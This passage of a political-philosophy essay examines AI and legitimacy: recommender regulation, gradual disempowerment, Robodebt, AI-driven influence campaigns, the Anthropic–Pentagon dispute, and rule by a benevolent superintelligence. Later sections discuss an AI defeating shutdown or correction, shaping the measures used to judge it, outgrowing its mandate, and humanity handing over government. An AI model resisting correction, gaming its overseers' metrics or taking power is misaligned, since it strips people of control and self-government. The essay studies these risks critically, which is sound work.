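This is a good reason to involve the people affected. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's designers usually decide what a recommender is for, try it on old data and then test it on users, who contribute mostly by clicking. The paper argues that users, creators and others whom the system affects should become full co-designers who help set its goals and judge whether it meets them. The method comes from Scandinavian labor movements, which used it to give workers a say in the technology they worked with. Rural patients who took part could object to the rule about outrage before it pushed anyone's post down the feed.

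Participatory design does best on the relational autonomy test, because it lets people help set the terms of the influence. It does little to prevent domination if the company can ignore the results. A workshop of forty people also can't represent ten million. The workers had unions, but users of a feed usually have no organization. Participants would need legal powers like the "participation teeth" that Maas proposes.

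According to *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025), the European Union's Digital Services Act has required large platforms since August 2023 to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, mental health and children. The Act also requires independent audits and more openness about how recommenders work. Under Article 38 of the Act as adopted in 2022, the largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

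The Act has the right target for the welfare test because it starts from harms, but Machidon objects that such rules don't require companies to change designs built to maximize engagement. The option without profiling is another user control, so it has the same limits as the chronological feed. The duty to reduce risks to public debate is more promising for the other two tests, because it covers what a whole society sees and someone outside the company can enforce it. How far it constrains an operator depends on that enforcement, especially since the platform is the first to assess its own risks.

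A regulator that supervises public debate also has power over it, and the Turkish case is a warning that a government might abuse that power. Courts and published reasons for the regulator's decisions would make abuse harder. Hamilton favors supranational bodies like the EU because single countries struggle to control multinational companies, and would extend the idea of "the people" across borders to match. A supranational body may be necessary to force a company to open its records and obey a ruling. But a referendum belongs to the country that holds it, so that country should write the rules for feeds during the vote, and the supranational body should enforce them.

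## AI acting for states: power over citizens, over other peoples and over the state itself

Governments that regulate feeds and assistants also use AI to assess taxes, pay benefits, guard borders and plan military operations. The company behind an AI assistant can mislead voters, but a state can take their money or imprison them. On Pettit's view, citizens' shared control over the state makes this power acceptable. AI could weaken that control without anyone changing the constitution or canceling an election.

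### Why governments answer to their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments answer to their citizens partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this need may matter even more than elections. Citizens do the work that produces tax revenue. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers have therefore had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

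Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need their people less than other governments do. They can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing many citizens, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put most states in a similar position. Suppose 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work. A year-long strike by a tenth of workers would then cut its revenue by about 8%. If AI companies' profits replaced most of that income, so that only 20% of revenue depended on people's work, the same strike would cut revenue by about 2%.

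Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. This would weaken what Pettit treats as the final check on a state, the people's readiness to resist it. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI might also become too complex for citizens to challenge without another AI's help.

None of this requires a misaligned AI. The tax system could collect exactly what the law requires, and the police system could follow every lawful order. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its specification. AI would then come to govern gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. For a long time this might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help with poverty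 but could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

People's political power depends less on being needed than this argument suggests. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete hard for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of a government's revenue. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and its army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire too. We don't yet know what happens when a government needs hardly any of its people, because no country has been in that position.

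### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat society as a passive recipient of technology. In Jedlička's view, the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe all push in the same direction. Their account leaves out the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process, such as people deciding that AI threatens them, organizing against it and provoking others to organize in its defense.

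English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance, partly because many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organize. AI is unlikely to spread everywhere at the same speed or with the same political results, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy.

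This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default future of every country, but it is weaker against the claim about bargaining power. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. The machine breakers had much less, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. A strike by people whom nobody needs to employ would put little pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries that hold back to face competitive pressure, since a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, and citizens who want legal guarantees against an automated state should demand them while a strike would still put pressure on the state.

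### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019, an automated Australian scheme called Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe it. The software was far simpler than modern AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing, and the system would calculate that the government had overpaid them. They would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

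People could contest these debts by asking the department for a review and then appealing to a tribunal, and some won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, decided that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But a ruling at that level applied only to that case, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings. The department didn't appeal to a higher level, where a loss would have been public, and it kept sending demands to other people. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

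Jedlička could point out that people with very little economic power defeated the scheme, with help from lawyers, journalists and an online campaign. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that defeating it took three years, and that the government had been willing to treat these people badly.

Robodebt failed the welfare test because it charged people money they didn't owe and caused great distress. An AI that read every payslip correctly might pass that test. It could still fail the non-domination test, because the right to appeal is not an effective check if an office can repeatedly lose on the same point without changing its practice. To control the office's power, claimants would need rulings that bound it in every similar case and a court that could suspend the system while it heard the dispute.

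Under the relational autonomy test, it matters that each claimant received a separate letter. Someone who gets one mistaken demand is likely to blame a clerical error or their own records. Claimants could object to the averaging rule as a group only after comparing their letters and discovering that a rule existed. A government could make this much easier by publishing how its systems reach decisions and how often people overturn those decisions.

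The same test shows what would be wrong with gradual disempowerment even if public services improved every year. Citizens would still vote, but they would become less able to change their government's aims as officials came to rely on systems that neither officials nor voters understood. The welfare test might show no problem until the government stopped treating people well, and by then citizens might be unable to do anything about it.

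### Covert campaigns against other peoples

In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from Russia, that were writing posts in German about that year's federal election. Some of the posts supported the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than a hundred fake political personas on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. Anthropic thought this resembled state operations but could not confirm that a state was behind it.

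Neither company found evidence of a large effect, which is consistent with the experiments in which covert persuasion changed few votes. But a campaign that fails can still be wrong, just as covert steering by an assistant can.

International law offers two possible explanations. One is the right to self-determination. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development, and it requires states to respect this right. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has said that states must therefore not interfere in other countries' internal affairs in ways that harm the exercise of the right. But the right belongs to peoples, so the committee does not accept complaints from individuals under Article 1. A German voter, for example, could not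 use the article to bring a case against Russia.

The other is the rule against intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States had broken the rule by arming and training the contra rebels. An election is clearly a matter for the state that holds it, but a misleading post doesn't force anyone to do anything. Hacking vote-counting machines would fit the rule better, since it would take the decision away from the voters.

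Some lawyers respond by stretching the idea of coercion to include manipulation, which the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin thinks is a mistake. In a 2017 article, Ohlin argued that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election is better described as a violation of self-determination. An election is how a people expresses its will, and outsiders who secretly take part distort that expression whether or not they coerce anyone. Ohlin's later book, *Election Interference* (2020), emphasizes that the Russian operatives pretended to be Americans. A French newspaper that endorses an American candidate doesn't deceive its readers in this way, because they know the speaker is foreign and can weigh the opinion accordingly. Ohlin therefore favors making foreign political speech identifiable rather than banning it.

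Ohlin's argument explains what is wrong with a failed campaign. It resembles Stilz's objection to the imagined referendum in occupied Germany, since in both cases outsiders take part in a people's decision. It is weaker as an account of existing law, because states developed the right of self-determination mainly to end colonial rule and have seldom invoked it against foreign propaganda. Ohlin also needs a fairly sharp line between insiders and outsiders, which is hard to draw for emigrants who can still vote or for refugees who can't vote yet but will live under the result.

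The welfare and non-domination tests lead to much the same conclusions here as for an assistant's covert steering, although a few fake accounts give their owner far less power over the country. Under the relational autonomy test, the damage is to public debate. Voters who meet a hundred invented Germans may form a false idea of what their fellow citizens think and become suspicious of real Germans who hold the same opinions.

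Disclosure would remove much of that damage, but it would not limit the influence of a foreign assistant that most of the country consults. Such an assistant may influence far more votes than any network of fake accounts, even if everyone knows it is American or Chinese.

### Depending on another country's AI

Mollen (2025) notes in *Struggling with generative AI* that governments increasingly see their dependence on digital infrastructure providers as a limit on their sovereignty. If a country's hospitals, tax office and benefits system all rely on an AI model that runs in a foreign data center, the foreign government can order the supplier to cut off the service. Even hinting at a cutoff during trade talks could be enough to win concessions.

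The law of non-intervention offers little protection against this. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had also stopped its economic aid, cut its imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo, and the court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention. By the same reasoning, a state could probably stop its companies from selling AI to a country that had built its public services around it, unless a treaty said otherwise. Such a ban could be lawful even if it left the government unable to pay pensions, although on Ohlin's view a troll farm might violate self-determination without changing any votes.

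The welfare test can include this risk. Suppose the foreign model adds 10 units of welfare a year, but each year there is a 5% chance of a cutoff that would remove 150 units. The expected loss is 7.5 units a year, so the country is still 2.5 units better off than with no AI. But if a weaker domestic model would add 4 units a year without that risk, the foreign model fails the test when compared with the best alternative. If the foreign government also used the threat of a cutoff to win concessions, the calculation would have to include that harm, which the country would suffer even in years when the service ran perfectly.

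Dependence on a supplier can still pass the other two tests. Young thought peoples inevitably affect one another, and asked whether they had a say in the terms. The non-domination test depends on whether the supplier or its government can withdraw or change the service at will. Several suppliers in different countries would help, as would a treaty backed by an independent court.

A country can also get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on its own computers. Nobody abroad could then switch it off or change it overnight. But the model would still reflect decisions that someone else made in training. Jedlička calls these "foundational imprints" and cites reports that some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, in line with China's rules on AI content. If schools elsewhere adopted such a model, their pupils would get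 answers that a foreign government's censors had shaped. This is mainly a problem for the relational autonomy test, and the country's own institutions can remedy it by testing and retraining the model, or by using several models with different origins. Many poor countries can't yet afford to do this alone, which is a good argument for Young's joint institutions.

### A supplier against the Pentagon

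Even a state that buys its AI domestically may depend on a company it doesn't control. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raises the question of who should have the final say in such cases. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the main facts.

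American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

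Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The case for the government starts from democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's executives. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit, which could be dangerous during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, stresses the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps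 control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own, and its limit on surveillance by saying that the law was not written for what AI makes possible. The first reason is mostly technical, but the second is a political judgment, so Estlund's question about experts applies to it: even if Anthropic is right, what makes it boss? The company can answer that it didn't claim to be. It declined to sell a service for two purposes and offered to help the department move to another supplier, and refusing to take part in something needs much less justification than forbidding others to do it.

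### Does a developer's hold on its models check the state?

Anthropic's power depends partly on how much technical control it has over its models. The District Court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. The two limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

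Training also gives a developer some control over what a state can do with its AI. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court in a parallel case noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to the District Court's record, one such incident occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that needs the newest model therefore depends on decisions its supplier has not made yet, although the Pentagon does test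 each model before using it.

This is real influence, but it is well short of a veto as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The company's refusal protected citizens very little, because another supplier could do the surveillance. If every capable developer refused, citizens would be much better protected, and a handful of executives would have something much closer to the veto Hegseth described.

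If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a supplier's refusal seems more valuable, since it might replace some of the refusals that automation removes. But it isn't equivalent to them. An unlawful order to spy on a whole city would once have needed thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them could have refused or told a newspaper. A company's refusal may depend on one chief executive, who can change their mind for a contract.

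The state's power over its suppliers also needs a check, and American courts have disagreed about whether the government exceeded that power in Anthropic's case. The government had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws. On August 27, 2026, the District Court ruled that the measures before it were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not punish Anthropic for its views. The court also found that the government had acted without fair process, and that Anthropic did not fit a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

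On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other law, 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions, and that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc reports. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

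On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so the label upheld in September remained in force. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

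Under the welfare test, the dispute is about consequences. If Claude would misidentify targets more often than soldiers do, a limit on autonomous weapons saves lives, whoever imposes it. But if the limit delays a defense against an attack, more people may die. Neither the company's good intentions nor the president's election would settle whether the limit saves lives.

By the non-domination test, both Anthropic and the Pentagon hold power that needs better checks. Anthropic faces competitors and courts, but the public has no say in where the company draws its limits. The Pentagon answers to Congress, judges and voters, which is a strong reason for it to have the final word on military operations. That reason weakens if officials can ruin a company for refusing their requests, because then no supplier will dare to refuse and people outside the government may never learn what it asked for.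 The District Court seems right that the state may take its business elsewhere but needs evidence and a fair hearing before it labels a critic a danger to the country.

The relational autonomy test supports having the dispute in public. Americans could argue about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance partly because the company and the government disagreed openly. They would have had less to argue about if the supplier had quietly accepted every term. Other peoples had no such chance to influence the terms. Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans, and its policy for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

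Congress could limit both uses by law. The law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, courts could enforce it, and voters could get it changed if it proved too strict or too weak. Until then, a developer's refusal can at most delay such uses until a competitor agrees to support them.

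## Government by a benevolent and more capable AI: does kindness or consent make it legitimate?

Congress can overrule both Anthropic and the Pentagon because neither is strong enough to ignore the law for long. A superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain, might be strong enough. Suppose such an AI wanted only what was good for a country's people and would govern them better than any government they had ever had. Its rule would resemble Sweden's imagined takeover of Canada, except that the people might have asked the AI to govern them.

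### Would a kind superintelligence still be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that computers might one day take control and that, if we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about such a future have concentrated on making sure that the computers will be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not solve the main problem. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks the argument into premises, which amount to this:

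1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot control how it does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not control how it did so.
5. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second and third premises come from Pettit's theory of freedom. The fourth needs defending, because an AI's friendliness might seem to limit what it can do to people.

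An AI might interfere with people only when this was good for them. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator, because they are free only until he changes his mind. His power would be compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to achieve it, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow grants that this idea has some merit. But citizens must also be able to stop a government when its reasons don't convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt. If ten million people voted to demolish a dam and the AI disagreed, they would depend on its willingness to obey.

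Finally, the AI's designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a system with such a limit would count as an agent. A permanent limit would also be dangerous if the designers had misunderstood people's interests. For example, an AI permanently committed to lengthening lives might refuse to let a dying patient stop treatment.

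There is very little difference between an AI that never wants to harm people and one that is unable to want to, and if it were certain that an AI was unable to, it would be hard to say what people had left to fear. But its developers won't have that certainty. At best they will have good evidence from its behavior so far, and people living under its rule would have no remedy if that evidence turned out to be misleading.

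People living under a superintelligence would also have reason to please it, much as cats and dogs please the people who feed them. Sparrow allows that we should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, for example if only a superintelligence could stop a plague that was about to kill nearly everyone. But he says we should see this prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

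### The same argument about God

Luck thinks the argument proves too much. God could also interfere in people's choices without their having any control over it, so anyone who accepts the argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. This would follow even if God had never intervened in the world, as long as God could. Luck relies on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and have no irrational impulse to do anything else.

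Luck finds that Sparrow's replies about AI apply equally well to God, so they don't show a difference between the two cases. God's goodness doesn't help, since a benevolent ruler can still dominate. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God from power if they objected. God is presumably unable to have wicked desires, but few people think this stops God from being an agent. (If it doesn't, a built-in limit on an AI's desires need not stop the AI from being an agent either.) Nobody could meet God as an equal, so God would also fail Pettit's eyeball test.

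A republican could accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God, and he suspected that many people share his "cosmic authority problem". A difference that matters more for politics is that God is good by definition and nobody built God, whereas a company that built a superintelligence would have imposed a ruler on billions of people who had no say. They would have a complaint against the company even if the ruler turned out to be perfectly good.

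Luck would give up the premise that people should want to be completely free. He describes a future in which a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests helps people become rich and decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they attack every alien civilization that might build a superintelligence, until they have destroyed or enslaved all other sentient life. In a second version, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. Luck infers that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something exists that would interfere with us only when it was right to do so.

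He supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some limited power to dominate their children, because removing it would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. It would be wrong to interfere with a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burned the child with a cigarette.

The alien case shows that some things are worse than domination. But stopping people from attacking others is a much narrower power than governing them, and most republicans already accept that police may use it if the public controls the police. Parents' power over children is temporary, and courts can take it away. Luck acknowledges that adults lack the vulnerability that may justify this power, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. If he is right, we might reasonably be glad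 that such an AI existed, but that wouldn't give it the right to rule, just as being glad to have sensible neighbors doesn't give them the right to run your household.

### An AI that people can switch off

The fourth premise assumes that people could not control a superintelligence. Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" among writers on the subject that such an AI could defeat attempts to limit its power. If people could reliably correct it or shut it down, even against its wishes, it would not dominate them, however clever it was.

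Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down, despite having incentives to resist. Rost considers three ways a superintelligence could be corrigible. It might sincerely value accepting correction, but then people would have to know that they had aligned it successfully. Its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it isn't the superintelligence people were worried about. Rost adds that a superintelligence might choose to accept correction because it could govern more effectively if people trusted it.

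An AI that sincerely accepts correction is much better than one that doesn't. But by Pettit's standard, its acceptance is another form of goodwill, and people would be free only if they could still stop the AI once it no longer accepted correction. If only the developer can correct the AI that runs a country's courts, the developer is its citizens' master. To be free, the citizens would need something like a parliament that could order a shutdown by an ordinary vote, and independent engineers who could carry out the order.

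The switch must also remain usable. Suppose shutting the AI down would cost the country 2% of its income in the first year of its rule but 40% in the twentieth, because by then nobody else would know how to run the power grid or pay pensions. Parliament would have the same legal power to shut it down in both years, but could hardly afford to do so in the twentieth. A country could reduce this danger by training human officials and suspending the AI for a week every year to see whether they could manage without it.

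Ancient Rome had a similar problem with its dictators. It appointed them in emergencies, for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans and would have suffered for refusing to leave. Where such pressures are weaker, emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. An AI might feel no shame about staying in power and might have no peers whose opinion it cared about.

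### May a people give up its power to govern?

Suppose the people want the AI to govern them and vote for it. Democracies already delegate important decisions to experts whom voters don't elect. Many let a central bank set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term, even if prices then rise. Voters don't need to understand the bank's models to see that it has missed a 2% inflation target when prices rise by 9%. As Rost explains, the legislature can question the bank's leaders, replace them or change its mandate. An AI could have a similar job, such as dividing river water among provinces, and the people would keep their self-determination as long as they could take the job back.

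A permanent transfer of power is different. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect people's choices about their own lives for the sake of their freedom, and a person who becomes a slave gives up that freedom permanently. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". His argument applies even to the imagined slave who consents to a fully benevolent master.

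People make other choices they can't reverse. A kidney donor can't get the kidney back, and a people may sell territory or join a larger state. But the donor goes on making decisions, and so do citizens who can vote in the larger state. A people that permanently handed its government to an AI would give up every later decision about how to govern itself, including whether the handover had been a mistake.

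A people also has less right than an individual to make such a choice, because the choice binds others. If seven million of ten million voters approve a permanent handover, they commit the other three million to it. If everyone can vote from 18 and dies at 78, with equal numbers at every age, half of the adults alive 30 years later will have been too young to vote on the handover or not yet born. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can usually amend them. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish democracy, but this protects later voters' power to govern themselves.

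Defenders of a permanent transfer of power to an AI could say that a revocable transfer would let a demagogue take power back for bad reasons. This is a good argument for making revocation slow, for example by requiring two votes a year apart, but not for making it impossible. A vote to transfer power would also give the AI little legitimacy if voters had learned about the proposal mainly from that AI.

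Mill's views only partly support opponents of AI rule. In the same book, he accepted despotism over peoples he called "barbarians", provided that it improved them, and a superintelligence might put all of humanity in that category. But in 1861, he argued that even a good despot should be distrusted, because a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all of a people's affairs would leave them mentally passive. Under the relational autonomy test, this objection also applies to revocable delegation if people delegate so much that they lose the habit of forming their own aims.

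### Six conditions for a governing AI

Rost asks what happens to delegation when the AI is far more capable than everyone who oversees it. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI really tries to do its job, so none of the problems he finds depend on its being hostile. He then applies six conditions and treats each as necessary.

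| Condition | What it requires | The problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | They may be unable to follow the reasons | New political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and control its power | It could get around their controls | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | It does almost everything better than they do | Better institutions |
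| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces sanctions | Overseers may be unable to judge its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Technical progress |

Rost calls the first four failures structural because they would arise however the system was built, and they get worse as the gap in ability grows.

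The subsidiarity problem shows how even an obedient AI could end up governing nearly everything. Legislatures that see how well it checks treaties may vote to put it in charge of fisheries and then taxes. In a pandemic, people may let it exceed its mandate and approve this afterward because it worked. And since treaties affect trade, which affects jobs, the limits of its original mandate are vague. Every step could be democratic, or at least popular. Independent reviewers who can enforce the limits would help, but many existing safeguards are weaker. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law isn't the Union's business. If enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can still go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because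 the member governments did not support it.

One objection to the six conditions is that Rost takes them from theories of democracy, so it is no surprise that an AI fails them. He replies that existing institutions have mixed records on the conditions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that unelected bodies can meet the conditions, but it won't convince someone who thinks only results matter and never accepted most of the conditions.

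### Overseeing a ruler that nobody can follow

Rost traces the most serious failures to a single assumption that theories of government have always made, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A secretive central bank can still have to answer questions in parliament, and if it answers badly, its leaders can still be removed, so one check can work when another fails. But all of these checks require overseers who can judge the bank's performance. Rost argues that if an AI is so much more capable than its overseers that they can't judge it, the checks will fail together.

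He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't understand even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk, provided the judges were warned about its limitations. The program's developer kept its method secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. A superintelligence's reasoning might be too complex for anyone to understand.

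This claim seems too strong, because people can often judge a decision without following how someone reached it. Suppose an AI searches billions of possible train timetables and recommends one. No human could repeat the search, but passengers can see that the new timetable cuts the average journey from 50 minutes to 40 and that no village loses its last train. Rost argues that an AI would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways that humans can understand. But here the AI's advantage is in finding the timetable, and people need to understand only what is good or bad about it.

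Citizens can also compare results. Suppose an AI runs the ambulances in five of ten similar provinces. Yearly deaths on the way to the hospital fall from 100 to 80 per province in those five, and from 100 to 95 in the others. Citizens can credit the AI with saving about 15 lives a year in each of its provinces, even if they don't understand how it dispatches ambulances.

But this works only if people can trust the numbers. Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judged it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about. People would at least need to count the deaths independently. Many decisions also have no obvious measure of success. Saving 15 lives doesn't settle whether a country should close its rural hospitals, and nobody can rerun a fifty-year energy policy to see whether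 an alternative would have worked better.

His claim therefore holds better for an AI with a broad mandate than for one with a narrow job whose results people can measure. He suggests something similar when he proposes that designers might restrict a governing AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. Understanding the AI's decisions would not be enough in any case, because people could follow every step of its reasoning and still have no way to stop it.

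### The dispute over handover in November 2026

In a handover, a society transfers governing decisions to AI, either by choice or gradually without deciding to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI community regard some version of this as one of the better possible futures. She distinguishes it from successionism, whose supporters would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it. People who favor a handover want humans to survive and live well, but under an AI's direction.

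Teslo finds it hard to get a concrete account of how government by a benevolent AI would work. She starts with an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander describes several versions. She thinks he prefers the one called "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names the other four as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI that did only this, and that people could dismiss, might leave a society to set its own aims. "God" would not, because people would give up their choice of aims and their power to change their minds. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under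 it, and when most of humanity would have consented.

Some people welcome a handover and others are resigned to it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. This is a personal estimate, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

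Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, made a similar observation in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. The published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), includes a note that the views are his own, not necessarily OpenAI's. If he is right, many people may be working toward a future they don't want because each assumes that nobody can prevent it. Even a true prediction that AI will govern us would not give anyone the right to make it happen.

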